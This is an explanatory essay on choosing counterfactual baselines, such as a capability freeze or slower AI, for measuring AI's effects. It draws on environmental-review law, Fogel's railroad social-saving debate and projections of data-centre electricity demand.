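# The world without further AI development as a baseline for judging AI's effects

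## What "a world without further AI" can mean

A counterfactual baseline is the world without the thing whose effects someone wants to know. The effect is the outcome with the thing minus the outcome without it at the same moment. For example, if a motorway is planned beside a village, the baseline for 2035 is the village in that year with no motorway, and the effect on noise is the difference between the noise levels with and without it. Nobody can measure both levels, so at least one has to come from a model, a comparison with similar villages, or argument.

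Claims about the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) compare two worlds, even when the people making them mention only one. This is true of predictions that AI will raise electricity demand, add a percentage point to economic growth, or double the speed of later AI research. The second world is often one with "no further AI progress", in which models stay as good as they are now and everything else carries on. That description fits at least four different worlds, and the effect of AI can be several times larger when measured against one than against another.

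### Static and dynamic baselines

The simplest baseline is a static one, which holds everything at today's level, so the effect is the difference between before and after. Anyone can measure this baseline, but using it attributes every change in between to the thing being assessed. Suppose a new motorway is being assessed, and by 2035 electric cars have made the roads quieter and the nearby village has doubled in size. A static baseline would count both changes as effects of the motorway. A dynamic baseline lets population, technology and the economy keep changing without the thing being assessed. It has to be forecast rather than measured, and the forecast can be wrong, but the comparison is then between two versions of the same year.

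Lawmakers faced this problem in environmental review, and in both the United States and Europe they came to require more than a description of present conditions. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to publish a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The current text, in the U.S. Congress's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* and the section after it (42 U.S.C. § 4332), requires the agency to examine a reasonable range of alternatives. If one of them is to take no action, the agency must analyse the negative environmental impacts of "not implementing the proposed agency action".

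Congress added those words only in June 2023. Before then, the statute required only "alternatives to the proposed action", and the explicit duty to study inaction came from regulations by the Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory body in the White House. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal of all those regulations, so the duty now rests on the statute. Agencies write their own procedures, and the Council's nonbinding *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* repeats the statutory clause nearly word for word.

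Congress did not explain how to picture the world in which the agency does nothing. The Council's general counsel had done so much earlier, in *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), a memorandum the Council has since withdrawn. For a new project, "no action" meant that the project would not happen, but the agency also had to count what other people would predictably do instead. For example, if refusing a permit for a railroad to some facility would lead to a new road and more trucks, the no-action world includes them. The baseline therefore has to include the substitutes people would turn to, as well as growth in population and incomes. Substitutes matter a great deal when the baseline removes a whole technology, as when the economic historian Robert Fogel subtracted railroads from nineteenth-century America.

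The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), which governs environmental assessments of certain public and private projects, requires both a static and a dynamic picture. Under point 3 of Annex IV, as amended in 2014, the assessment report must describe the current state of the environment and outline the "likely evolution thereof without implementation of the project". Confusingly, the directive uses "baseline scenario" to mean only the current state. It also limits the outline of future change to natural changes that can be assessed with reasonable effort. The clause does not mention economic and technological change, which is most of what matters for AI. The directive therefore supports the principle that a baseline changes over time, but gives little guidance on how to project those changes.

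These rules are also hard to apply to AI because AI development is already under way, whereas a motorway is a new project. *Defining the no-action alternative for National Environmental Policy Act analyses*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, notes that the meaning of "no action" seems clear for newly proposed federal actions but is ambiguous for continuing ones. The Council had resolved the ambiguity in 1981 by treating "no action" on a continuing programme as "no change" from the present course, and dismissed the alternative of no management at all as "a useless academic exercise". AI is currently improving rapidly, so if a government takes no action in this sense, the improvement continues. "No further progress" is then one of the most drastic alternatives, even though it sounds neutral.

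### Four baselines

In a *capability freeze*, AI models stay as capable as they were on a stated date, while AI adoption and all other technological progress continue. Hospitals without that date's AI software later buy it, and office workers get better at using it. In a *full freeze*, adoption stops too, so the same models do the same amount of work for the same users while the rest of the economy grows. An *AI-free world* also removes existing AI. In a *slower-AI baseline*, AI progress continues but is slower or starts later.

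A full freeze and a capability freeze can differ greatly. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for British policymakers, puts the weekly users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at roughly 200 million in mid-2024 and around 800 million by late 2025. A full freeze dated mid-2024 would leave out all of that growth. A capability freeze with the same date would keep some of it, but not all, since part of the growth presumably came from better models. The user numbers don't show how large that part was.

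The line between capability and adoption is also less clear than the definitions suggest. The Government Office for Science expects that, even if AI progress slowed markedly, companies could still gain capability by finding new ways to integrate existing systems and build products on them. Suppose models stop improving in January, and in June a firm connects one to a laboratory's instruments so that it can run new kinds of experiments. An analyst could count this as a gain in capability or as adoption of an existing model, and either choice works for a baseline if applied consistently. A capability freeze in the narrow sense allows the June product because the underlying model is the same.

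A world without AI is also hard to define, because spam filters, machine translation and search ranking all use machine learning, and most of them are older than chatbots. Anyone using it as a baseline has to decide how far back to remove AI and what people would have used instead.

Of the possible baselines, slower AI is the closest to what official scenarios describe. The five British scenarios fall into three groups, in which AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or "taken off". Progress doesn't stop in any of them. A takeoff is a period in which AI progress, or growth driven by AI, speeds up sharply. A slower-AI baseline may also contain a takeoff, only later. In that case, the difference between the baseline and the world with faster AI can be enormous for a few years and then shrink, so a single figure for "the effect of AI" depends heavily on the year in which it is measured.

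### The same ten years under four comparisons

The invented numbers in the table show why the choice of baseline matters. In this example, a region's electricity use rises from 100 units today to 180 in ten years with AI developing as it actually does. The other figures are what the region would use in year ten under each baseline.

| Baseline | Use in year ten (invented) | Effect of AI (180 minus baseline) |
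|---|---|---|
| Today's level (static) | 100 | 80 |
| Full freeze | 122 | 58 |
| Capability freeze | 140 | 40 |
| Slower AI | 165 | 15 |

The region uses 180 units in every row, but the share of the increase attributed to AI falls from all of it in the top row to less than a fifth in the bottom one. The gaps between neighbouring rows break the 80-unit increase down by source. Population, incomes and other technology would add the first 22 units, from 100 to 122, with AI held still. The spread of today's models to more users adds another 18, AI progress at the slower pace adds 25, and progress at the actual pace rather than the slower one adds the last 15.

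The table omits an AI-free world because calculating that baseline requires the net amount that existing AI adds to today's 100. This is the amount existing AI uses minus what its users would consume by other means. If the net amount is positive and persists, the baseline is below 122 and the effect is above 58.

So two analysts can agree on every fact and still report 58 and 15, if one is estimating what all further development and use of AI adds and the other is estimating what a moderate slowdown would save.

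### Why a freeze needs a date

The meaning of "today's models" changes every few months. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of software tasks that leading models complete by themselves about half the time. Measured by roughly how long a skilled person would take, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a factor of 180. The Office warns that the figures cover one kind of task at partial reliability, so they don't show that everything else about AI grew 180-fold. But a capability freeze in March 2024 would clearly produce a different world from one in February 2026, so a study's baseline is ambiguous if it leaves out the date.

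Changing the freeze date between studies does more harm than failing to state one, because it is harder to notice. In the invented region, a capability freeze dated today gives a baseline of 140 units in year ten and an effect of 40. In year five, a new team updates the study and freezes AI at that year's level. The baseline now includes everything developers released in the first five years, so the year-ten figure rises to, say, 160, and the effect of AI falls to 20. If another team repeats the exercise in year nine, the baseline may be 176 and the effect 4. Each study correctly answers its own question, but someone who reads them in sequence will think that AI's share of the problem is vanishing. The measured effect falls only because each new baseline includes more of the earlier AI. A series of such studies needs to use one date throughout, or the later studies have to report the earlier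 effects alongside the new ones.

### Three tests

A baseline can fail in three largely independent ways, so it helps to check for each separately. The description may be too incomplete to specify one world, the world it describes may be internally inconsistent, or that world may not correspond to a choice anyone could make.

Specification comes first because the other two depend on it. A description should be specific enough that two people who read it could work out roughly the same world. For a freeze, it needs to include the date, the systems that count as AI, and what happens to adoption. For slower AI, it needs to include the amount of slowing, but that alone is not enough. AI progress slows in two of the Government Office for Science scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", yet they describe different worlds. In "Slow Burn", adoption stays limited and AI causes less disruption than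 expected. In "Open Frontier", adoption is significant, labour displacement is considerable, and security measures struggle to contain many of the harms.

Philosophers test a counterfactual by asking whether the facts it holds fixed are consistent with its premise. In "The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals" (1947), Nelson Goodman noted that the claim that a certain match would have lit if scratched relies on holding some facts fixed, such as that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room. But if we also hold fixed the fact that the match did not light, then scratching it with oxygen present implies that it was wet. So we cannot hold every actual fact fixed. Goodman required the fixed facts to be *cotenable* with the premise, meaning that they would not have been false had the premise been true. He saw that this definition uses one counterfactual to explain another, and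 he did not find a way out of the circle, but it is still useful as a working rule. Suppose an analyst freezes AI capability but keeps technology companies' investment rising on its recent path. Capital spending by the largest of these companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, at least partly because they expected better models. If the models stopped improving and everyone knew it, some of that spending would not happen, so the investment path is not cotenable with the freeze.

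David Lewis tried to avoid the circularity in Goodman's account. In *Counterfactuals* (1973) he proposed that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A and without C. The answer then depends on what "closer" means. Kit Fine objected that, on a naive reading, "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" comes out false, since a world where the wire fails and life goes on resembles ours far more than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 that what counts most is a match in history up to about the moment of divergence, with the laws of nature taking their course afterwards, and that loose resemblance later on counts for little or nothing. An analyst building a baseline should likewise keep the past as it was up to the date of the freeze and then follow the consequences, without adjusting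 them to fit the familiar forecast, even if the result ten years on looks nothing like the world we have.

One of the rules that Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin give historians and political scientists in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) is to rewrite as little history as possible. A freeze that starts today follows this rule better than an AI-free world does, because it leaves the past unchanged, while an AI-free world requires undoing decades of research and everything people built on it. But even a freeze that starts today needs a cause, which has consequences of its own. Politics could go on much as before if researchers ran out of workable ideas, but a ban enforced by every major government would add to the baseline a degree of international cooperation that would change a good deal besides AI.

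The British scenario team did something like a cotenability check by hand. For its first set of scenarios, built in 2023, it took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The Office excluded estimates of each scenario's likelihood from the scope of the 2026 report.

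That last choice is defensible, because an improbable world can be coherent. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts, but we can suppose that it does and work out who wins the bet. A worldwide halt in AI progress starting tomorrow is also very unlikely, but we can describe it without contradiction, give it a cause and trace its consequences. A scenario in which investment continues on trend but models stop improving may seem modest and realistic, yet it is incoherent. The low probability of a freeze counts against using it as a forecast, but not against using it as a baseline to subtract from a forecast.

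For decisions, the right baseline depends on who is deciding. A council considering a permit for one data centre cannot stop AI progress by refusing, so its baseline is a world in which AI continues and the operator perhaps builds in the next county. A company considering AI software should compare itself with and without the software, in a market where its competitors have it either way. National regulation might slow AI somewhat, so a baseline with slower AI suits it. A coalition of all the leading AI countries could conceivably agree on something close to a capability freeze. Such a pause would probably end one day, and developers could then immediately use the computing power that had accumulated in the meantime, known as the hardware overhang.

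### The case for the freeze, and against it

Of the four baselines, the capability freeze is what people most often mean by "no further AI progress", and there are decent reasons for choosing it. It is simple to state. It does not require the analyst to forecast AI progress in the baseline world, which is useful because experts find AI progress the hardest thing to forecast. A freeze with a specified date also stays fixed, since the models of that date are on record and other researchers can test them, whereas a slower-AI baseline changes whenever its author revises what "slow" means. Finally, the freeze isolates the effects of AI progress, because the two worlds are assumed to differ only in that progress and what follows from it.

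The main objection to assuming that "all other technology continues" is that technologies depend on each other. If chip designers, chemists and programmers already work with AI and would have worked with better AI next year, a freeze slows progress in their fields to some extent. The usual growth forecasts may not help in estimating the baseline, because they may already include the effects of future AI. The Government Office for Science, for example, expects AI to become the main source of continued productivity growth in Britain. An analyst who uses such a forecast as the no-AI trend is including later AI in the baseline. A freeze would also have an opposite effect, because money and engineers no longer needed for AI would go to other work.

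Defenders of the freeze can say that every counterfactual about a large technology has such links, and that the analyst's job is to trace the important ones and state which of these the estimate leaves out. The omissions may be small over two or three years, or for a quantity that AI has little indirect influence on, but over twenty years they may be larger than the effect itself.

The other objection is that hardly anybody can choose a freeze. No firm or regulator has that option, and even a group of governments would find it hard to enforce. The defender replies that a baseline need not be an option, since physicists measure temperature from absolute zero without being able to reach it. That is a fair point about measurement, but it works less well when the number is used to make policy. A minister who hears that AI adds 40 units in the invented region will easily conclude that her government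 could avoid 40 by acting, when the most it could bring about is the slower path, which would avoid 15.

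## American railroads: the classic attempt to subtract a technology

Economic historians have argued since the 1960s about how much poorer the United States would have been without railroads. Many believed that the American economy could hardly have grown as it did after 1840 without them. Robert Fogel replied that their evidence showed only that railroads and the economy had grown together. Railroads had taken most of the freight from boats, but if the two were nearly interchangeable, shippers would have switched for a small saving, and the country would have lost little by staying with boats.

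Fogel estimated the loss for 1890, first for long-distance farm freight in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) and then more broadly in his 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth*.

### Social saving, step by step

Fogel's measure, which he called the *social saving*, is what it would have cost to move a year's freight without railroads, minus what it actually cost. Dividing this by national product gives the loss as a share of the economy.

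The 1962 paper covers about 15.7 million tons of wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from Midwestern markets such as Chicago to cities in the East and South. Fogel drew a random sample of 30 routes, which averaged 926 miles by rail and 1,574 by water. But water was much cheaper per mile. Carrying a ton of wheat one mile between Chicago and New York cost 0.52 cents by rail and 0.14 cents by water. On his figures, the actual freight bill was about $87 million and sending everything by water would have cost about $49 million, so water looks $38 million cheaper at this stage of the calculation.

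If that were the whole cost, nobody would have used the railroads. Freight rates left out most of the drawbacks of shipping by boat, so Fogel put a price on each omitted drawback.

| Extra cost of doing without railroads | $ million | How Fogel estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 | Tons, distances and rates |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 | Insurance at about 1 percent of the cargo's value |
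| Moving cargo between vessels | 16 | Two transfers per ton at 50 cents each |
| Slow boats and frozen waterways | 48 | Interest and storage on larger stocks |
| Wagons to cities away from water | 20 | A tenth of the freight, carried 50 miles |
| Canals and channels paid for by taxes | 18 | 6 percent a year on $293 million |
| **Social saving** | **70** | |

The third of these extra costs had seemed impossible to measure. Waterways closed for about five months a year, and historians had treated this as proof that boats could never have replaced trains. Fogel pointed out that merchants could have got through the winter by keeping more food in the eastern cities. He allowed for extra stocks equal to five months of shipments, plus another month's worth because boats were slower. Holding those stocks, worth about $297 million, would have cost $18 million a year in forgone interest and $30 million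 in storage.

The total of $70 million was about 0.6 percent of the 1890 national product of $12 billion. Fogel rounded this share up to about 1 percent and calculated that a loss of that size would have delayed the economy's growth by about three months.

He also argued that the true loss was smaller than his estimate. The estimate assumes that an economy without railroads would ship the same goods between the same cities, but people would have grown more food near the eastern cities and shipped less. Suppose 100 tons travel by rail at $1 a ton, and the price by water is $1.50. The social saving is $50. But if shipping 20 of those tons is worth only $1.20 a ton to the shippers, then without the railroad they will keep those tons at home and lose 20 cents a ton instead of 50. The total loss is $40 on the other 80 tons plus $4 on these 20, or $44.

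The same paper contains a second estimate, for a country with no usable waterways. Wagons cost about 25 cents per ton-mile. Hauling the corn and wheat 900 miles by wagon would have cost an extra $2.86 billion, and Fogel thought livestock and road building would raise the figure to about $4 billion, more than a third of national product. That is over fifty times the estimate with boats, even though the trains and the food they carried are the same in both.

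### Farms, wagons and new canals

Long hauls were the easy case for Fogel because all the big Midwestern markets were on navigable water, but farms often were not. In the 1964 book, he estimated that wagons were too expensive for farms more than about forty miles from a waterway to be profitable. According to National Review, 76 percent of farmland lay within that distance of the waterways of 1890, including abandoned canals. Fogel counted most of the value of the remaining land as lost.

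*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) reports that Fogel's book put the total loss from moving farm products without railroads at 2.7 percent of the economy. For everything railroads carried, Fogel estimated a loss of at most 5 percent of national product, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*.

Fogel then asked what Americans would have built if they had never had trains, and drew up a plan for about 5,000 miles of additional canals. Including these canals further reduced his estimate of the railroads' economic benefit. The economic historian Paul David noticed that the reduction implied a return of more than 50 percent a year on the cost of digging them. If that is right, a baseline with no railroads and no new canals is implausible, because somebody would have built such profitable canals. But Fogel may have overestimated what the canals could do, and later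 work suggests he did.

### What the freight bill leaves out

*Paul A. David*, by Guinnane and Wright, describes David as an early practitioner of cliometrics, Fogel's kind of history, which studies past economies with explicit models and statistics. David's main criticism, made in a 1969 article, was that cheap transport may allow producers to work on a larger scale and therefore at lower cost. For example, a factory that sells ploughs to the whole Midwest might make them for $8 each, while one that sells to a single valley might need $10 each. If freight becomes expensive and the big factory loses its distant customers, buyers pay more for ploughs as well as for transport, but the social saving counts only the extra cost of transport.

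Fogel had openly assumed in 1962 that national income would fall only because transport used more resources, and that all other resources would stay fully employed. In his 1979 reply to critics, *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy*, he still held that assuming a fixed volume of freight gave an upper limit on the loss, because any freedom to ship less would make it smaller.

The later evidence on factories mostly favours Fogel. Hornbeck and Rotemberg report that historians generally think doubling a nineteenth-century manufacturer's inputs roughly doubled its output, which suggests that the economies of scale David emphasised were small. In their own data, counties that gained better access to markets got more factories, while the average factory stayed about the same size. But David was right that counting only the extra cost of freight could leave out a large part of the loss from removing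 railroads, even if economies of scale were not the main reason.

Scale matters for the canals too, because Fogel assumed that boats could carry far more freight without charging more per ton. He had some grounds for this, since most water routes had spare capacity. The likely bottleneck was the Erie Canal, which carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and had room for 10 million. Fogel thought the traffic might reach 13 million tons without railroads, and planned to use the costs of New York's larger Barge Canal if traffic exceeded the Erie's capacity.

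### Could railroads have been missing in 1890?

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster raised a more basic problem in *Logic and Society* (1978). A historian needs a theory of how inventions come about to say what people would have used instead of railroads. Fogel had suggested, for instance, that motor vehicles might have arrived sooner. If the theory is that strong demand for cheap land transport leads engineers to invent it, then the same demand, in a country that already had steam engines and iron, should have led them to invent the railroad. A historian with a weaker theory can remove the railroad without contradiction, but has less basis for saying what would have replaced it. This is the cotenability problem again, with the laws of invention held fixed.

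Elster's remedy was to look for a branching point, a moment from which history could have led to an 1890 without railroads. nLab's *Linear logic, Mozilla Rust?* quotes a passage in which Elazar Weinryb concludes that Fogel should have followed the alternative history from about 1830, when railroads came to the United States. Weinryb calls this "a huge task".

Engerman (1980), in *Counterfactuals and the new economic history*, replied to Elster on behalf of the economic historians. He saw little disagreement in principle between them and Elster on how to use counterfactuals, and worried that broad philosophical questions would distract from what most of the controversy was about.

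Fogel's calculation survives Elster's criticism if it only estimates how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 without trains. Boats, wagons and their prices are all on record, so that estimate doesn't need a theory of invention. But Fogel wanted to draw a conclusion about half a century of growth. He argued that railroads had been less efficient before 1890, so they must have saved little in earlier years too. That is reasonable for each year's freight bill taken separately, but it doesn't settle whether, after sixty years without railroads, the same people would have been living in the same places with the same amount to ship.

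### Measuring the loss through land

Later economists let more of the economy adjust. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, a paper that shares its main title with Fogel's book, replaced the forty-mile rule with a measure called market access. They built a database of railroads and waterways and found the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. A county has good market access if it can trade cheaply with many people. In the simplified form that Hornbeck and Rotemberg also use, the market access of county *o* is

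MA(o) = Σ τ(o,d)^(−θ) × L(d)

where the sum runs over all other counties *d*, L is a county's population, and τ is the delivered cost of goods relative to their cost at the place of origin. The number θ says how strongly trade falls as that cost rises. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate it at 3.05, so if transport doubles the cost of goods, the people at the destination count for only about an eighth of what they would if transport were free.

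Farmland became more valuable where market access improved between 1870 and 1890. Donaldson and Hornbeck used this relationship to estimate what farmland would have been worth with the railroads removed from the database. They put the loss at 64 percent of the country's farmland value in their 2013 draft and at 60 percent in the version published in 2016. In the draft, extra canals would have made up for only 13 percent of the loss and better country roads for 20 percent, so canals were a much poorer substitute than Fogel had thought.

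Donaldson and Hornbeck's overall loss is still surprisingly close to his. The 60 percent applies to the price of farmland, which is a stock of wealth, and the yearly income from the lost value is 3.2 percent of national product. They look only at land because workers and capital in their model can leave a county that becomes poorer. Land cannot move, so the whole loss ends up in its price. This method works if every other input is paid exactly what it contributes.

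### Why the loss became so much larger

Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped that last condition. In the manufacturing censuses of 1860 to 1880, manufacturers in the average county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take the remaining 20 cents as a sign that manufacturers used less of these inputs than was efficient, perhaps because they could charge high prices or had trouble borrowing.

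Suppose a mill loses some customers because freight is expensive, and cuts its output of flour by $100. This frees $80 worth of grain, labour and machinery, so the country is $20 worse off, a loss that freight bills don't include. The country gets the $20 back if the workers move to another mill with the same margin, but not if they never came to America.

The study compared 1,802 counties and found that those with larger gains in market access also had larger gains in the value of output minus the cost of inputs, mainly because they used more inputs. It then used a model of the national economy to estimate the effects of removing or changing the railroads. The losses below are reductions in that same measure, as a share of national product.

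| Baseline for 1890 | US population | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No railroads | As in reality | 5.5% |
| No railroads | 33% lower | 14% |
| No railroads | 66% lower | 26.7% |
| No railroads, Fogel's extra canals | Adjusts fully | 23.5% |
| Railroads at twice the price | Adjusts fully | 8.7% |
| Only the railroads of 1860 | Adjusts fully | 15.6% |
| Only the railroads of 1880 | Adjusts fully | 2.6% |

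The loss of 5.5 percent does not include the direct cost of more expensive transport. Adding Fogel's 2.7 percent gives about 8 percent, three times his estimate. Most of the further increase in the third row comes from a smaller population. In that row, people leave the United States or never come until the remaining workers are as well off as they were in reality, which leaves the population two-thirds smaller. The authors think the truth lies somewhere between this and a fixed population.

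A smaller population alone would not have produced the larger figure. Donaldson and Hornbeck's model also implied a 58 percent fall in population, but the estimated loss was 3.2 percent because, in that model, losing a worker reduces output by no more than the worker's wage. The loss is large only when the economy loses many people and materials that would each have produced more than they cost. This is why Fogel's upper limit fails. People's adjustments reduce the loss when prices reflect full value, but when prices don't, a mill owner who sensibly cuts production can increase the national loss.

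Workers fare worse in the case with the smaller loss. With a fixed population, people crowd into the areas near water and real wages fall by about a third, although the measured loss is only 5.5 percent. In the 26.7 percent case, wages do not fall, and America has fewer people because some live elsewhere. So the choice of what to hold fixed affects who bears the loss as well as its size.

The authors equate 26.7 percent with roughly 12 years of productivity growth at the rate of American manufacturing. Fogel's 1 percent loss corresponded to three months of growth. The two figures measure different things, but a reader could take either as the answer to how far the railroads brought growth forward.

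The reliability of the higher estimate depends mostly on those 20 cents. If part of that money paid for costs that the census failed to record, the true loss is smaller. The authors had detailed data only for manufacturing and assumed similar margins in farming and elsewhere. Without margins outside manufacturing, the loss falls to 16.5 percent. Their narrow 99 percent confidence interval, from 24.7 to 26.9 percent, reflects sampling variation in the measured margins but not uncertainty about these assumptions.

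### How replaceable the railroads were

The last two rows of the table resemble a dated freeze. They stop the network from growing after 1860 or 1880, but trains on the existing lines still run at 1890 prices. The technology therefore improves while its spread stops, whereas a capability freeze stops the improvement and lets the spread continue. The date matters as much here as it does for AI. Stopping construction in 1860 costs six times as much as stopping it in 1880.

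The other rows show how much the result depends on the substitute. Fogel's canals make up for 12 percent of the loss from having no railroads, while railroads at double the price make up for 67 percent. A study will therefore find a modest effect if it compares the actual network with a more expensive one, and a large effect if it leaves people with boats and wagons. The amount of freight that railroads carried isn't enough to determine the effect. Railroads dominated American transport in 1890, yet one of these estimates puts their value at less than 1 percent of national product. A widely used technology can be fairly easy to replace if people have something nearly as good and enough time to switch to it.

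Fogel's baseline also gave the economy time to adjust. It assumed that merchants had stocked their warehouses before winter and that the abandoned canals had reopened. If the trains had stopped without warning in January 1890, when the northern waterways were frozen, much of the Midwest's grain could have moved only by wagon. For those months, the loss would have been closer to his second estimate than to his first.

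## Data-centre electricity: how much demand AI adds

Operators can meter how much electricity an AI server uses, but how much AI adds to total demand depends on what would have happened to the same chips, power lines and customers without AI. Similarly, the amount of freight that railroads carried was a poor guide to their value, because shippers could have moved much of it in other ways.

AI runs mostly in data centres, buildings full of servers that also handle email, video and company records. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. The IEA reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that electricity use that year rose by 17 percent across all data centres and by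 50 percent in those built mainly for AI, while world electricity demand grew by 3 percent. The agency expects electricity use in the AI-focused centres to triple between 2025 and 2030.

The IEA has since raised its projection slightly. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI-optimised facilities responsible for about 75 percent of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, an article from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, puts the extra use by AI data centres at 350 TWh a year within four years.

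If AI-focused data centres triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030 and account for three quarters of the total rise from 485 to 950 TWh, they add about 350 TWh. That increase is twice their starting use, so they would have used about 175 TWh in 2025 and would use about 525 TWh in 2030. All other data centres would go from about 310 to 425 TWh. This is a rough estimate that combines two editions of the IEA's forecast, and other researchers arrive at less. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review of more than 100 studies, puts AI's use at 30 to 50 TWh in 2023 and 200 to 400 TWh in 2030.

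Even the present level is an estimate, because many operators don't publish how much electricity their data centres use. Kamiya and Coroamă found estimates of global use in 2023 ranging from 190 to 2,000 TWh. They narrowed this to 300 to 380 TWh by comparing the best global studies, adding up regional ones, and reviewing the records of 60 large operators. So a static baseline, usually easy to measure, is uncertain here by tens of terawatt-hours.

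### From metered use to added demand

The metered electricity use of AI servers would equal the demand AI adds only if, without AI, nobody would have used the chips or the grid connections for anything else, nobody would have done the same work with other software, and all other users would have consumed as much electricity as they do now. None of these conditions holds exactly, so the metered figure needs several corrections.

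The easiest correction is to subtract the growth in computing that would have happened anyway. The Star's headline *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) attributes the whole doubling to AI, but the IEA report it quotes calls AI the most important driver "alongside growing demand for other digital services". In the rough totals above, these other services account for 115 of the additional 465 TWh. Some work on AI servers also replaces older computing. When an online shop switches its product recommendations to a new AI model, it can turn off the old software, so only the difference in electricity use is added demand.

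AI also takes servers and grid capacity from other uses. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now supply. Suppose a grid operator has one 100-megawatt connection to offer, and a data centre gets it ahead of a steelworks that would have used it fully. The data centre can use as much power as 100,000 households, but regional demand is no higher than it would have been without AI. The data centre's net addition to demand grows as the operator builds more lines and the steelworks gets its connection a few years late. Chips are scarce too. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027. If a manufacturer switches a production line to this memory, it makes less for ordinary servers, so fewer of those servers are built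 and they use less electricity in total.

Other users may also cut back if AI raises the price of electricity, so total demand can rise by less than AI uses. In a hypothetical region, everyone else uses 100 units and AI uses 10. If AI raises the price by 8 percent, and each 1 percent rise makes other users consume 0.25 percent less, they use 2 fewer units and total demand rises by 8. The IEA points out that prices may instead fall where power plants and lines have spare capacity, because data centres help pay for them. If the price falls by 4 percent in the same region, other users consume one more unit and total demand rises by 11.

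Efficiency is the hardest correction to make. According to the IEA, the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. AI's metered use already reflects that gain, so subtracting it again would count it twice. The correction should instead subtract the electricity that AI-funded improvements save in other computing. Heavy spending on AI chips gives chipmakers money and a reason to develop chips that do more per watt, and some of those improvements probably reach ordinary servers. If ordinary computing would have used 5 percent more than 425 TWh without them, AI's added demand is about 21 TWh lower than its metered use. The 5 percent is invented, and it is uncertain whether the correction should lower or raise the estimate, since without AI some of the same engineers would have worked on making ordinary servers more efficient.

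AI can also change energy demand outside data centres. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, compared with trends without that growth. Even 1 percent is roughly 1,200 TWh on the agency's figures, more than it projects for all data centres in 2030, although the total includes oil, gas and other fuels as well as electricity. AI may also save energy in factories, buildings and transport, though measuring those savings has its own baseline problems. An estimate of data-centre demand therefore leaves out AI's effect on demand elsewhere, which would be the larger of the two if growth responds as the IEA thinks it might.

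### One model run with AI and one without

An energy model can handle some of these corrections by simulating the world twice, with and without an AI sector. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) did this for the United States in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, using the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates energy supply, demand and prices over several decades. Their "business as usual" run has no separate AI sector. Their second run adds a sector that sells AI computing and buys electricity in the same market as everyone else. Confusingly, they call the second run the "baseline".

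The model calculates AI's electricity use in year *t* as

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

where S is the amount of computing that AI does and γ is the electricity needed per unit of computing, including cooling and other overheads. In the main AI run, γ stays fixed. AI data centres then use about 420 TWh a year by 2030 and 830 TWh by 2050, roughly 10 percent of US electricity in that later year.

Two elasticities determine the percentage change in demand for computing when income or price changes by 1 percent. The income elasticity is 2.5, so demand for AI computing rises by about 27 percent when the economy grows by 10 percent. The price elasticity is −0.7. When Kim and colleagues varied the price elasticity from −0.2 to −1.2, AI's electricity use changed by no more than 5 percent, but raising the income elasticity to 3.5 increased it by about 150 percent by mid-century. They had little evidence to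 choose between these values. They took income elasticities of 1.6 to 2.0 from comparable services and extended the range to 2.5 to explore faster adoption, so the main run already uses the top of that range.

Total US demand in 2050 should rise by somewhat less than AI's own load of 830 TWh if AI competes with other buyers and pushes up the price of electricity. The paper graphs total demand in both runs but gives a number only for AI's load. The difference depends on how other users respond to prices and on how cheaply the power industry can expand. The 5 percent result doesn't measure this difference, because the price elasticities that Kim and colleagues varied describe AI's customers. The price effect may well be small by 2050, because investors will have had decades to build power plants. It is likely to be larger in 2030, when shortages of equipment and grid connections still matter.

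The business-as-usual run, which serves as the run without AI, probably contains some of the electricity that AI was already using. Fan, Wilson and colleagues explain in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* that official statistics count data centres as part of commercial buildings, and that modellers use such statistics to set the starting point of their projections. The run is therefore somewhere between an AI-free world and a full freeze, and adding a complete AI sector to it may count some electricity twice.

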